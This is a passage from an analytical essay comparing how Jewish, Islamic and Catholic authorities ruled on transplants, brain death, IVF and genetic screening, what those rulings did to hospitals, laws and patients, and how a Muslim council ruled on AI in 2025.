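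In *Human Genome and Future Bioengineering* (2019), the International Islamic Fiqh Academy reaffirmed that resolution and added rules for CRISPR, a tool that edits DNA at a chosen place. Doctors may use it to prevent or treat disease once medical authorities accept it as safe and effective, but not for cosmetic purposes. The Academy refused to allow mitochondrial transfer, which uses another woman's egg to replace a mother's faulty mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. Mitochondria contain only 37 of roughly 20,000 human genes, but the Academy held that replacing even these confuses lineage. It also feared that the procedure might cause disease.

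Newer tests read an embryo's DNA without altering it. Whole-genome testing reads nearly all of it. Polygenic screening adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to estimate the chance of a disease such as diabetes or predict a trait such as height. Most common diseases also depend on diet, age and luck, so a high score is a much weaker warning than inheriting a Tay-Sachs mutation from both parents. In 2025 the secretary general of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy in Jeddah urged fatwa bodies and health institutions to follow the academy's existing resolutions on the genome and genetic engineering, according to its *Academy News Issue N58* (2025).

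Those resolutions do not mention risk scores, and a jurist could use them to argue for or against selecting embryos by score. Screening for disease fits the permission for prevention. Choosing the embryo with the best score for height looks like enhancement, but Resolution 203 forbids changing the genetic make-up of offspring, and selecting an embryo does not change its genes. To prohibit that choice, a jurist would have to argue from the purpose of the ban, or from the Mecca ruling that only disease justifies a medical choice of sex.

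A posek could cite Feinstein's answer for or against polygenic screening. People may be obliged to take a test because it is easy, but Feinstein also worried about the alarm that small risks cause, and most polygenic risks are small. Rosner had already asked, in a passage reproduced on Sefaria, whether screening should include diseases whose outcome is uncertain. A more accurate score would not answer the Catholic objection, because the clinic would still be choosing among embryos. The academy's warning about eugenics applies more directly to polygenic scores than to Tay-Sachs screening, because the scores rank embryos that may all be healthy.

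## How the rulings affected hospitals, laws and patients

Dor Yeshorim can count the matches it advises against, but few religious rulings leave such a clear record. Hospitals, parliaments and families usually have several reasons for what they do, and a ruling may be only one of them. A ruling's influence is easiest to prove when a legislature copies its conditions into a statute or a hospital adopts it as policy, and hardest to prove in private decisions, where researchers mostly rely on what people say they know and would do.

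### Israel: the rabbis' conditions become law

The Israeli Supreme Court accepted brain death on medical grounds alone in *Balkar v. State of Israel*, a 1987 decision cited in *Shefer v. State of Israel*. A man convicted of murdering his wife argued that doctors had killed her by removing her life support. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that he had set her on fire and pushed her from an upper floor, and that doctors found her brain was no longer working when she reached hospital. Justice Moshe Bejski had studied the Chief Rabbinate's guidelines but held that only modern medical principles could determine the time of death. Sources at the Rabbinate said the decision did not conflict with halakha, at least in this case.

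Israeli hospitals also did not wait for rabbinic approval. From 1996 a Health Ministry guideline let doctors diagnose brain death at the bedside and required an instrument test only in doubtful cases, although the Rabbinate had wanted one every time. Religious parties discouraged the public from donating organs until the state met further conditions, and fewer than half of families agreed to donate. In *Death and euthanasia in Jewish law*, the Reform rabbi Moshe Zemer blamed the low rate on Auerbach, Waldenberg and Elyashiv, who taught that families who agreed were consenting to murder. He offered no data, but the Rabbinate's 1986 permission had not persuaded most families.

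The Knesset passed the *Cerebro-Respiratory Death Act, 2008* (2008) on 24 March 2008, and it took effect in August 2009. The Chief Rabbinate Council had endorsed the bill unanimously. According to The Forward's *Israeli Rabbinate Okays Bill Equating Brain Death With End of Life*, it did so after the bill's sponsor, Otniel Schneller, agreed that families could reject a diagnosis of brain death. Several of the act's conditions come from the rabbis:

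- Doctors must prove that the patient cannot breathe unaided. They normally do this with an apnoea test, in which they disconnect the ventilator for several minutes and watch for any attempt to breathe as carbon dioxide builds up in the blood.
- They must confirm the diagnosis with an instrument that shows either no blood flow to the brain or no electrical activity in it. The hearing test that the rabbis chose in 1986 is one of five options.
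- Two specialists must make the diagnosis, and neither may be treating the patient or working in transplantation. Both need accreditation, and their training must cover halakha.
- A ten-member committee accredits the doctors and inspects hospitals. Three members are rabbis whom the Chief Rabbinate recommends.
- Doctors must inform the family beforehand and take account of any wishes the patient put in writing. If the family reports that brain death conflicts with the patient's religion or worldview, the ventilator must stay on until the heart stops.

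In 1986 the rabbis demanded a representative with a veto over every diagnosis. The act instead gave them seats on the supervising committee and a role in training the doctors.

The law's immediate effect was fewer brain death diagnoses. *Brain Death Determination in Israel* (Cohen, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2012) examined every suspected case in the law's first two years. Doctors declared brain death in 160 patients in 2009, about 91 per cent of those who appeared to meet the criteria, and in 122 patients in 2010, or 67 per cent. The number of doctors authorised to make the diagnosis fell from 210 to 102 because many refused to take the required course. Some rejected parts of the law, and some objected to the Rabbinate's influence over what they considered a medical decision.

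Cohen and colleagues found 60 patients in 2010 whom doctors suspected of being brain-dead but did not declare dead. In 26 cases the obstacle was the instrument test. Half of these patients had had part of the skull removed to relieve pressure, which can let blood keep flowing through a brain that shows no other sign of function. In seven cases the patient's oxygen fell too low for doctors to finish the apnoea test. The new law, unlike the old guideline, did not let them use another test instead.

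The families of the other 27 patients objected. The law tells doctors to consider what the patient wrote, but no one asked for or recorded a written wish in any of these cases. Doctors stopped when relatives opposed the diagnosis, whether or not the reason was religious. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the doctors were unsure what the law meant, feared lawsuits, or did not want to confront grieving people. Parliament had written the provision mainly for Haredi Jews, but doctors extended it to everyone.

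Most of these problems had practical solutions. In 2011 the authorities allowed a radioactive tracer scan that works even when part of the skull is missing, and the number of diagnoses returned to 160. In January 2012 they introduced an apnoea test that leaves the patient connected to the ventilator. *Brain Death Determination in Israel* (2022), a follow-up study with the same main title, covers 2010 to 2019 using records of diagnoses, accredited doctors and obstacles, with no comparison group. Failures because relatives objected fell from 26 a year to five, and failures because doctors could not complete a test fell from 33 to two. The number of accredited doctors reached 456, about twice the 210 that the follow-up gives for 2010. But Cohen and colleagues gave 210 as the number before the law, so the increase from 2010 may instead have been more than fourfold.

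### Did the law persuade Israeli families?

The follow-up also reports that consent to donation rose from 49 to 60 per cent, and suggests that the Rabbinate's support may be part of the reason. The best data on this come from *Changes in consent rate, expressed deceased donation decision-making, and family interactions* (2021), by Cohen and Ashkenazi, who work for Israel's National Transplant Center. They compared the families hospitals approached before the law with those approached several years after it.

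| Measure | 2004–2009 | 2016–July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent, all families | 46.4% | 61.8% |
| Consent, Jewish families | 49.8% | 67.5% |
| Consent, Muslim families | 20.0% | 27.2% |
| Refusals citing religious belief | 37.6% | 27.3% |
| Consents citing "the right thing to do" | 7.0% | 26.6% |

The number of consenting families rose from about 58 a year to about 94, but several other things had changed too. *How did organ donation in Israel become a club membership model?* recounts that the Knesset passed a transplant law on the same day as the brain death act. The transplant law gives priority for an organ to people who have been registered donors for at least three years, and to those who agreed to donate a dead relative's organs. In 2014, the hospital coordinators who ask families for consent began practising difficult conversations with actors. Annual campaigns presented donation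 as normal behaviour.

Muslim families are a rough comparison group, because they met the same coordinators and could earn the same priority but had no religious reason to care what the Chief Rabbinate thought. Cohen and Ashkenazi attribute the overall rise in consent to Jewish families because the Muslim increase was not statistically significant, but the Muslim sample was small, at 234 families over both periods. Consent rose by many more percentage points among Jewish families, but each group's rate grew by a little over a third of its starting level. The figures are therefore compatible with a large effect from the rabbis' approval or with almost none.

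The fall in religious refusals is also uncertain, because coordinators recorded 393 reasons from 404 refusing families in the earlier period but only 161 from 267 in the later one. Families with religious objections may have become less willing to state them.

The ruling reached families most clearly by telephone. Coordinators can call a religious leader at any hour, preferably the family's own, and the leaders who take part have been trained in the medicine and law of brain death. Because of the ruling, a rabbi can assure a family that the Chief Rabbinate accepts the diagnosis. Many Haredi families still would not accept it. *Ten years of Israel's organ transplant law* notes that brain death is not uniformly accepted, particularly among the ultra-Orthodox.

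Living kidney donation, which nearly all rabbis encourage, grew faster than donation after death. *Emergence of an Israel faith-based community organization facilitating live donor kidney transplantation* reports that, relative to population, kidney transplants from living donors rose by 174 per cent between 2007 and 2016, compared with 64 per cent for those from dead donors. This fits the idea that rabbinic agreement helps, but the state had also started to pay living donors' expenses. Donation after the heart has stopped avoids the dispute over brain death, but not every religious worry. In *Uncontrolled Donation After Circulatory Death Kidney Transplantation*, surgeons at one Israeli centre found that families were still anxious about the body and the diagnosis.

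### Iran: a fatwa, a law and a budget

Iran is a better test of what a permissive ruling can do by itself, because the law came about a decade after the fatwa. Ayatollah Khomeini, who died in 1989, accepted brain death, although Setta and Shemie note that other Iranian jurists rejected his view. Taking organs from the dead still remained illegal. *Organ Procurement from Deceased Donors and its Impact on Organ Transplantation* (Kazemeyni and Aghighi, 2012) reports that surgeons relied mostly on living donors and at one time imported kidneys from countries such as the Netherlands and South Africa.

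Parliament legalised organ donation after brain death in 2000. Four doctors from different specialties, none of them from a transplant team, must agree on the diagnosis, and the family must consent even if the patient carried a donor card. The government then set up a national network, required hospitals to report brain deaths, and opened units to find donors and recover organs. Between 2001 and 2010, liver transplants rose from 16 to 280 and kidney transplants from dead donors rose from 70 to 554.

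*Deceased donor kidney transplant policies in Asia* reports that the number of deceased donors rose only after the act, despite the earlier fatwa. The fatwa alone was therefore not enough. Money also contributed to the rise, since the health ministry gave the new units and hospitals a large budget, according to *Rate of Family Refusal of Organ Donation in Dead-Brain Donors*. Donors increased from 0.2 per million people in 2000 to 4.1 in 2010. *Organ Donation Motivators and Demotivators Among Families of Brain-Dead Patients* (Ahamdinejad, Ghasemi and Razban, 2026) reports a rate of 14.3 by 2019.

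It is harder to say whether parliament would have acted without Khomeini's approval. Transplant specialists evidently thought they needed it, since they asked religious authorities for fatwas before the law passed. They were probably right, because the Guardian Council can block legislation as un-Islamic.

### The Mecca ruling that surgeons passed over

Sunni transplant programmes could follow the Jeddah ruling of 1986, which accepted brain death, or the stricter Mecca ruling of 1987, which did not allow the removal of a beating heart. Saudi Arabia did not follow the Mecca ruling, although the council that issued it sits there. *Organ transplantation* reports that the country's first transplants from brain-dead donors took place just after the 1986 ruling, and gives a total of more than 3,600 organs from such donors by the end of 2008. Rady and Verheijde complain that transplant practice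 in Muslim communities has "largely ignored" the Mecca decree. Grundmann found that even scholars and media connected with the Muslim World League took no notice of it. In the early 1990s the League's journal said that Islamic countries did not accept brain death medically or legally, overlooking the 1986 ruling and the Saudi programme.

Later figures show a similar pattern. Malik, Bhettani and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Trends in Organ Donation and Transplantation Rates Across Muslim Majority Countries*, studied 50 countries between 2013 and 2023. Almost all donation after death followed brain death, and only Bosnia and Herzegovina reported any donation after the heart had stopped, which is the kind the Mecca ruling allows. The Saudi doctors had a religious ruling from Jeddah that allowed what they wanted to do, and the Mecca council had no power to stop them.

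Several governments in the region recognised brain death in the years after the Jeddah ruling, but the ruling may have influenced them less than the timing suggests, because they could also copy the American model law of 1981. Grundmann attributes Saudi Arabia's success with transplants to scholars' approval, legislation and government support together. The national transplant centre checked the whole country every day for possible donors, and the armed forces helped with transport. In the United Arab Emirates, surgeons recruited from different countries disagreed about methods, which helped to paralyse the programme. Egypt had surgeons, but influential jurists rejected brain death, and no law recognising it passed in the period Grundmann studied.

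The 1986 permission has led to little donation across the 50 countries. Malik and colleagues found 0.9 dead donors per million people in 2023, barely up from 0.8 ten years earlier, and 29 countries reported no transplant activity. If Iran has about 1,000 donors a year, as Ahamdinejad and colleagues' figures imply, it accounts for more than half of the total.

Malik and colleagues also compared these countries with others in the same regions, adjusting for factors such as income, health spending and road deaths. The countries without a Muslim majority had about four times the rate of donation after death, but no significant difference in living donation. Religious unease about corpses or brain death would produce this pattern, but so would a shortage of intensive care beds and trained coordinators. Living donation needs far fewer of these, and national income is a poor measure of their supply.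 The comparison also cannot separate the effect of rulings from that of custom.

### Catholic hospitals

Catholic bishops can act more directly than a fiqh council, because many hospitals need their approval to call themselves Catholic. The United States bishops require Catholic hospitals to make compliance with their directives a condition of employment and of a doctor's right to practise there. The directives apply the doctrinal office's prohibitions on IVF, donor conception and surrogacy, and also forbid sterilisation for contraception. A hospital may still investigate infertility and offer the treatments the Church accepts.

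According to the Catholic Health Association, Catholic hospitals care for about one in seven American hospital patients. Most American IVF takes place in private practices and university clinics, however, so Catholic hospitals' refusal to offer it probably sends more couples elsewhere than it stops. Sterilisation is a better measure of the directives' effect, because a woman can most easily have it while she is in hospital to give birth. The economists Elaine Hill, David Slusky and Donna Ginther found in 2019 that Catholic ownership reduced the rate of tubal sterilisation per hospital bed by 31 per cent. The rate of caesarean sections, which the directives permit, did not change significantly, as it probably would have if the fall in sterilisations had come from a general difference in maternity care.

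Some hospitals have chosen to lose the Church's approval rather than follow its rulings. In 2010 the bishop of Baker, Oregon, ended Catholic sponsorship of St. Charles Medical Center in Bend because it would not stop sterilising patients, and the hospital continued to operate without the sponsorship. In Belgium, the hospital of KU Leuven, a Catholic university, has offered IVF for decades despite *Donum Vitae*.

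### What believers know and do

Afzal Aghaee, Dehghani and colleagues (2015), in *Awareness of Religious Leaders' Fatwa and Willingness to Donate Organ*, surveyed 400 new students of medicine and related subjects in Mashhad, Iran, in 2013, thirteen years after the law passed. Only 41.5 per cent knew the religious authorities' view of organ donation. Of those who knew that the authorities approved, 55.6 per cent were willing to donate, compared with 31.9 per cent of the others. After adjustment for age, sex, branch of Islam and knowledge of brain death, the odds of being willing were 2.56 times as high among those who knew.

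This is only a correlation. Students who already favoured donation may have been more likely to read about it and so learn of the fatwa, and the researchers did not measure how religious the students were. A 2023 survey in Saudi Arabia, *Awareness, Attitudes, and Willingness*, found a similar link between knowing of the fatwa and thinking donation is important, and has the same weakness. To show that a fatwa changes attitudes, researchers would need to survey the same people before and after telling them about it, and ideally compare them with people who were not told.

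People's stated willingness to donate is also a poor guide to what they do. In Mashhad, 73 per cent of the students said they would donate their organs after brain death, but only 3.3 per cent had a donor card. Ahamdinejad and colleagues interviewed 11 relatives of Iranian donors, who mentioned religion more often as a reason to donate than as a reason to refuse. All 11 relatives had agreed to donation, so the interviews cannot show how religion affected families who refused. According to the same paper, only about a quarter of eligible brain-dead patients in Iran become donors.

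Catholics' views on IVF differ most openly from their Church's teaching. In a Pew Research Center survey in April 2024, about two thirds of American Catholics said that access to IVF was a good thing, compared with 70 per cent of all adults. These Catholics either disagree with the doctrinal office or don't know what it teaches. The survey result doesn't show how many Catholics have used IVF, and the federal registry of IVF cycles does not record patients' religion.

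The Sunni couples Inhorn studied in Egypt did without donor eggs, but Egyptian clinics did not offer them, so a couple who wanted to ignore the ruling would have had to go abroad. This may be partly why the couples appear far more obedient.

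## Timing, expert advice and reversals compared

How slow a religious authority looks depends on the starting date used. The delay before a ruling can run from the technology's first clinical use anywhere in the world or from a formal request for a ruling. Where no dated request survives, the authority's first recorded consultation or debate can stand in for it.

A ruling can come many years after a technology's first use even when the authorities decide quickly. Christiaan Barnard performed the first human heart transplant in December 1967, and the Chief Rabbinate of Israel permitted the operation in November 1986, 19 years later. The decision itself took less than three months, counting from the Rabbinate committee's first recorded hospital consultation on 12 August 1986.

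| Technology and first clinical use | Authority | Ruling | Delay after first use | Delay after formal request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney from a living donor, December 1954 | Catholic: Catechism | By 1992 | Up to 38 years | No dated request |
| | Islamic: International Islamic Fiqh Academy (organs generally) | February 1988 | 33 years | No dated request |
| Heart transplant and brain death, December 1967 | Jewish: Feinstein and Unterman (forbidding) | About 1969 | About 2 years | No dated request |
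| | Islamic: Malaysia's fatwa committee (hearts from the dead) | June 1970 | 2.5 years | No dated request |
| | Islamic: International Islamic Fiqh Academy | October 1986 | 19 years | 10 months |
| | Jewish: Chief Rabbinate of Israel | November 1986 | 19 years | Under 3 months |
| | Catholic: John Paul II | August 2000 | 33 years | 15 years |
| In vitro fertilisation, July 1978 | Islamic: Egypt's state mufti | March 1980 | 20 months | No dated request |
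| | Islamic: Muslim World League council | January 1984 | 5.5 years | No dated request |
| | Islamic: International Islamic Fiqh Academy | October 1986 | 8 years | 10 months |
| | Catholic: doctrinal office | 1987 | 9 years | No dated request |
| Tay-Sachs carrier screening, 1971 | Jewish: Feinstein | 1973 | 2 years | No dated request |
| Embryo testing, 1990 | Catholic: doctrinal office | 2008 | 18 years | No dated request |
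| | Islamic: International Islamic Fiqh Academy | November 2013 | 23 years | 15 years |

Single scholars usually answered within a few years, and councils took longer. Israel's Chief Rabbinate and the International Islamic Fiqh Academy in Jeddah both took 19 years to rule on brain death and ruled within three weeks of each other, but their delays had different causes. Leading rabbis had already answered with a ban, and the Rabbinate's council reopened the matter partly because of survival figures in a 1984 medical paper on ciclosporin, a drug that stops the body rejecting a new organ. The Academy did not exist until 1981, which explains much of its delay.

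Religious authorities seem to answer a request sooner when doctors are waiting for the ruling before they act, as they were in Israel. JTA's *Health Ministry Gives Hadassah Hospital Permission to Perform Heart Transplant Surgery* reports that before the ruling, the ministry had authorised about a dozen operations a year, but the hospital's director still wanted an understanding with the chief rabbis. It adds that patients were advertising for donations because surgery abroad could cost more than $200,000. The popes were under no such pressure because Pius XII had left the signs of death to doctors, so Catholic hospitals could carry on while John Paul II considered the question for 15 years.

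An authority can also let a practice go ahead without ruling on it, which a table of rulings would not show. According to My Jewish Learning's *Ultra Orthodoxy and Organ Donation*, the Chief Rabbinate issued no ruling on liver transplants because Israeli doctors had less experience with them, but it did not object when surgeons performed half a dozen in a year.

Prohibitions can come much faster. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep, in February 1997. A symposium of physicians and jurists met in Casablanca that June, and about two weeks later the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Human Cloning* (1997) prohibited human cloning, before anyone had cloned a human being. Pius XII condemned laboratory fertilisation 22 years before it produced a baby.

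### How far doctors shaped the answers

All three traditions asked doctors for facts. In classical Islamic theory, a jurist may consult any competent expert to understand a new question correctly, but only a jurist may derive the ruling from scripture. Ghaly (2015), in *Biomedical Scientists as Co-Muftis*, argues that this division of labour broke down in the joint meetings of the 1980s. Ghaly, a professor of Islam and biomedical ethics in Qatar, studied the published debates and interviewed participants.

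Physicians and scientists largely set the agenda. The president of the Islamic Organization for Medical Sciences, Abd al-Rahman al-Awadi, was a physician and had been Kuwait's health minister. His deputy, Ahmad al-Jundi, was a pharmacologist whom the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Academy News* (2024) called "A Physician Among Theologians" after his death. Muhammad al-Bar told Ghaly that the councils in Jeddah and Mecca often asked him and a cardiologist colleague which medical topics to take up. Yusuf al-Qaradawi did not want to discuss human milk banks until the gynaecologist Hassan Hathout persuaded him, and some members of the Academy still thought the subject irrelevant to Muslims.

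Medical facts sometimes decided the answer. At a seminar in October 1989, the Jordanian jurist Muhammad al-Ashqar argued that testicle transplants were permissible. He reasoned that because the recipient feels pain in the organ and his brain controls it, the organ and any children are his. About ten scientists explained that the cells that make sperm would remain the donor's. He asked whether doctors could empty the testicles first, and they replied that the same cells would keep producing the donor's sperm. Al-Ashqar then withdrew his opinion in a postscript to his paper.

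Another seminar gave medicine priority over medieval law. Jurists needed a maximum length of pregnancy to decide whether a widow's or divorcee's child was her husband's, and many had allowed two years, five years or more. After hearing from obstetricians, the participants set the limit at 330 days. They accepted the one-year limit in some Muslim countries' laws as a margin of caution.

The doctors also interpreted scripture. At the Kuwait symposium of January 1985, the neurologist Mukhtar al-Mahdi reread a well-known hadith about the stages of growth in the womb and concluded that the soul enters the fetus at 84 days, not 120. No jurist present could recall such a reading, but none criticised it. When a Yemeni scholar, Abd al-Qadir al-Ammari, asked the physicians to leave the Quran to the jurists, one of them replied that a Muslim physician has a right to examine the evidence for a ruling.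 Five of the ten members of the drafting committee were scientists. Al-Qaradawi, who was chairing, protested, "For three days now, they have been trying to force their opinion".

"Co-mufti" fairly describes the doctors' part in choosing and drafting, but it overstates their control over the outcome. Many of the doctors at the same symposium wanted to call brain-dead patients simply dead, and the symposium declined. The Mecca council also heard from specialists but kept the heartbeat as its test of death, and in Jeddah only jurists may vote.

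In Israel the chief rabbis chose two physicians already trained in medical halakha, so the experts and the rabbis shared a vocabulary from the start. Avraham Steinberg, a physician and rabbi, wrote a special report for the committee, and the ruling's notes cite it for the ruling's five medical conditions. In *Chief Rabbinate's Unanimous Decision*, Steinberg recalls that the rabbis took their time and called expert witnesses. The rabbis, in turn, made the hospital add a hearing test to its protocol.

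The Vatican keeps its scientists further from its decisions. In 1985 a working group of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences settled its view of brain death in three days, but no pope endorsed the criterion until 2000. Scientists could have little effect on the Church's position on in vitro fertilisation, because its main objection was to replacing the marital act, and laboratory results have no bearing on that objection.

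Some critics think the doctors' influence began earlier, with the choice of question. Bouzenita, an Islamic scholar based in Malaysia, points out that secular Western medicine created most of the problems that Muslim bioethics now has to address, including brain death, and may bring its own ethics with it. In Contending Modernities' *Muslim Jurists’ Contribution to Islamic Bioethics*, Ghaly adds that medical information often carries value judgements that neither jurists nor scientists notice. Few of the jurists read English, and none specialised in medical ethics. Discussing Jewish law, J. David Bleich made a similar complaint. Setta and Shemie quote him as saying that medicine "does not define death; it defines physiological states".

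A mistranslated medical term shows the risk. The usual Arabic term for anencephaly, a condition in which a baby is born without most of the upper brain, means "without a brain". Bakr Abu Zayd, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's president, reasoned correctly from this translation that if babies could live for days with no brain, brain death could not be death. Al-Bar and al-Mahdi explained that these babies still have a working brainstem, which allows them to breathe.

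The criticism applies most strongly to brain death. Doctors asked whether the patient was dead, and many of them wanted a yes because other patients needed hearts. They could have asked instead whether surgeons may take organs from someone who is certainly dying, which would have made the moral choice explicit. The criticism applies much less to testicle transplants, because the jurists asked the decisive question, whose child any resulting baby would be, and the scientists only answered it.

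Doctors can also shape a ruling after it is issued, through how they cite it. *Brain death in Islamic ethico-legal deliberation* (2013) finds that medical journals and Muslim medical societies present brain death as approved by Islamic law, although the councils disagree.

### Reversals and dissent

A change counts as a reversal only if the same authority goes from allowing a technology to forbidding it, or from forbidding it to allowing it. Several changes that look like reversals don't meet this definition.

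| Change | Main cause | Is it a reversal? |
|---|---|---|
| Muslim World League council forbids a second wife to carry a couple's embryo, which it had allowed (1984–85) | New reasoning, which obstetricians supported | Yes |
| Chief Rabbinate allows heart transplants, which Chief Rabbi Unterman had forbidden (about 1969 to 1986) | New facts, with pressure from hospitals | Yes, though new people held the office |
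| Al-Ashqar withdraws his approval of testicle transplants (1989) | New facts | Yes, by one scholar |
| Feinstein allows a heart transplant after calling the operation murder (by 1986) | New facts | Probably; the evidence is second-hand |
| Kuwait's religious affairs ministry withdraws its 1981 answer on brain death (1984) | Doubts about the diagnosis | Disputed; accounts of the first answer conflict |
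| Al-Azhar's head rejects test-tube conception, but a later head had already allowed it (1970s and 1980s) | New leadership | Only if the office counts, not the man |
| Rabbinical Council of America drops its acceptance of brain death (2010–11) | New reasoning, then pressure | No; it became neutral |
| London Beth Din rejects brain death (2011) | Unclear | Setta and Shemie say so, without describing the earlier rulings |

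That makes three fairly clear reversals and one probable one. Two of the four moved towards permission and two towards prohibition, so these authorities did not simply become more permissive as a technology became familiar. No Catholic ruling counts as a reversal. The Church approved living donors after statements by Pius XII that opponents read as a ban, but he had never ruled on such donors directly.

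Outside pressure affected the timing and wording of decisions more clearly than their direction. The Forward's *May Brain-Dead Jews Donate Organs for Transplant?* describes pressure on the Rabbinical Council of America from member rabbis who accepted brain death and lobbied intensely, and from physicians angered by the study's claim that a patient could use an organ even if surgeons had removed it unlawfully. Kenneth Prager, who chaired the ethics committee at Columbia University's medical centre, made much the same objection as Robert Berman made to the London ruling.

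Dissent is far more common than reversal. The same history includes at least a dozen cases of a scholar or rival body contradicting a ruling, such as al-Sha'rawi's campaign against organ donation and Menashe Klein's ban on genetic tests before marriage. Dissent can also matter more to a family than an official reversal. When the former Liverpool footballer Avi Cohen was diagnosed as brain-dead after a road accident, Israel's Sephardi chief rabbi told his relatives that donating his organs would be a good deed. BioEdge reports that other rabbis talked them out of it, although Cohen had strongly advocated donation.

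Later writers can easily miss a reversal. *Religious aspects of assisted reproduction* names the Mecca council's 1984 ruling as one of two that guide Sunni fertility doctors. It summarises the position as excluding any third party, but the council did not exclude the second wife until 1985. Practice can also change without any authority changing its mind. *Challenges and Prospects for Surrogacy in Iran as a Pioneer Islamic Country* (Haddadi, Hantoushzadeh and colleagues, 2025) explains that Iranian clinics have offered surrogacy since 2003 by reading the embryo donation law broadly.

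### Four patterns, tested on genetics

Transplantation, brain death and in vitro fertilisation suggest four patterns. Genetic testing provides a check, because none of them depends on it.

**Authorities forbid technologies before they work but permit them only afterwards.** Popes and councils condemned laboratory fertilisation and human cloning before either had produced a child, but authorities permitted transplants and IVF only after doctors had shown that they worked. Rulings on genetics follow the same pattern. The Muslim World League council in 1998 and the International Islamic Fiqh Academy in 2013 both forbade using genetic engineering to improve offspring, years before the first gene-edited babies were born in 2018. They approved genetic tests after clinics had used them for decades.

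**Councils rule quickly when doctors are waiting for them.** The Academy in Jeddah took 15 years to rule on genetics, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates introduced premarital testing in the meantime. This fits the pattern but supports it only weakly, because genetics is also a much broader subject than a single operation. The cloning ruling shows that public alarm can speed up a council even when no patient is waiting.

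**New facts overturn rulings that rest on facts.** Once heart transplant recipients survived longer, the charge that surgeons were murdering them no longer held. The Catholic objection to IVF would stand at any success rate. Genetics hardly tests this pattern, because no authority has clearly reversed its position on it. The Academy reconsidered its 2013 resolution six years later and confirmed it. As the pattern predicts, more accurate embryo tests did not soften the Vatican's position.

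**Each tradition applies its old limits to the next technology.** This pattern was the best predictor. A reader who knew only the IVF rulings could have predicted that Muslim jurists would allow embryo testing but worry about mixed samples, that the Vatican would reject it, and that many rabbis would accept it to prevent a fatal disease. The pattern did not predict that the two Muslim councils would disagree about whether a state may compel couples to take a test, a question that their concern for lineage did not help answer.

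### How much weight the patterns can bear

Three traditions and four groups of technologies make a small sample, and the cases are not independent. The two Muslim councils shared advisers and sometimes members, and authorities in all three traditions relied on the same medical literature. Any pattern in so few cases could be due to chance, especially if a historian found it already knowing the outcomes.

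The selection is also biased towards famous disputes. Fewer than 20 of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's 255 resolutions appear in this history, and less famous questions may follow a different course. For example, the Academy's *Doctor's Ethics* (1993) postponed a decision on physicians' liability, as the Academy had done with brain death and IVF, but nobody cites that delay as evidence of a religion's attitude to medicine. Questions that no authority took up left no record.

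The start dates are also debatable. Setta and Shemie trace the first clinical description of brain death to two French doctors in 1959. Measured from then, the Chief Rabbinate's delay was 27 years instead of 19. Measured from when Hadassah's doctors had a protocol ready, it was one or two years, because the protocol's date is uncertain. The published translation gives 5 July 1984, but the Hebrew year printed beside it corresponds to 1985. Delays measured from a formal request depend less on such choices, but only five of the 14 rulings in the table can be measured that way.

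## Muslim councils and the Vatican on AI

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy in Jeddah ruled on AI two and a half years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It had taken eight years to rule on in vitro fertilisation and 19 to rule on brain death. The delay on AI would be longer if counted from the start of the field, which is more than seventy years old, according to the president of the university that hosted a conference in Fez in April 2026 (International Islamic Fiqh Academy, *Secretary-General Chairs the Session on “Coexistence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence”*, 2026). The Vatican began earlier, with a statement of principles in February 2020.

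### Resolution 258: permitted on six conditions

The council adopted its ruling in Doha, at its session of 4 to 8 May 2025. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines AI as a modern technology that simulates human intelligence, with many benefits and some potential harms. Developing and using it is permissible by default, on six conditions:

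1. The purpose, use, funding and outcomes of AI must be lawful.
2. It must be beneficial and guard against harm.
3. It may not insult or demean any belief, religion or religious symbol.
4. It must keep information safe and respect public and private rights and freedoms.
5. It must not threaten individuals, society or national security.
6. Its use must be honest, properly documented and transparent.

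The council also recommended a study of whether the law may grant AI legal personality, and specialised symposiums on AI and its ethics.

The second condition, that AI must bring benefit, fits badly with the default, which is the jurists' usual presumption of permissibility. Under that presumption, a useless but harmless program is allowed. Under the condition, its makers must first show that it brings benefit. The drafters may have meant only that the harm should not exceed the benefit, but they did not write that.

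The first condition is hard to meet for anyone who sells a general-purpose model, because the seller can't foresee everything customers will do with it. If "outcomes" is read strictly, the condition would forbid the product, and if it is read loosely, the condition would require little more than good intentions. The fifth condition lets each government decide what threatens its security, and a government could use it against a program that the government's critics find useful.

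The council did not say who pays when an AI system causes harm. It also did not mention employment, weapons, human-like robots, or whether a chatbot may answer religious questions.

The same session produced much more exact rules on other subjects. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Academy News Issue N57* (2025) prints a resolution on Islamic finance that tells banks' Sharia boards to reject any product the council has forbidden, and tells regulators to ensure that buyers of *sukuk* (Islamic bonds) really own the assets behind them. An auditor could check whether both rules were followed. But AI developers have no equivalent of the boards of jurists that Islamic banks employ, so it is not obvious who would have checked compliance with a precise resolution on AI.

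### What the 33 papers contained

The council had more detailed material than its resolution suggests. *Kerangka Fiqh bagi Kecerdasan Buatan dalam Islam* (Ashaari, Subri and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 33 papers on AI that jurists, muftis and academics from 20 countries wrote for the session. Subri, one of the reviewers, wrote one of those papers.

Seven papers dealt mainly with compensation. Fiqh already distinguishes a person who does damage directly from one who causes it indirectly, and the papers applied that distinction to AI. Ahmad al-Haddad of the United Arab Emirates and al-Hasan Jara of Benin compared an AI system to a riding animal, whose rider must pay for the damage it does. Other papers assigned liability according to what caused the error. If a diagnostic program misses a tumour, the manufacturer pays if the design was defective, and the doctor or the hospital pays if the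 doctor used the program carelessly.

A rider is present and holds the reins, but the owner of software that acts by itself may not learn what it did until afterwards. This difference weakens the animal comparison, though the comparison has the advantage of needing no new theory. Ashaari and colleagues concede that the line between direct and indirect causes becomes unclear in such cases. They suggest also asking who controlled the system, who could have foreseen the risk and who profited.

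The jurists disagreed about robots. Hadiths forbid making images of living beings, and some jurists think a lifelike robot imitates God's creation. Two of the seven papers on the subject rejected robots that look almost exactly human. Two others allowed them only in limited cases of need, such as medicine or security, and three were more lenient, partly because a machine has no soul.

Disagreement may explain why the resolution leaves out robots, but not why it leaves out liability. All seven papers on compensation concluded that people, not machines, must pay for the damage, so the council could have adopted at least that point.

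### The Riyadh Charter

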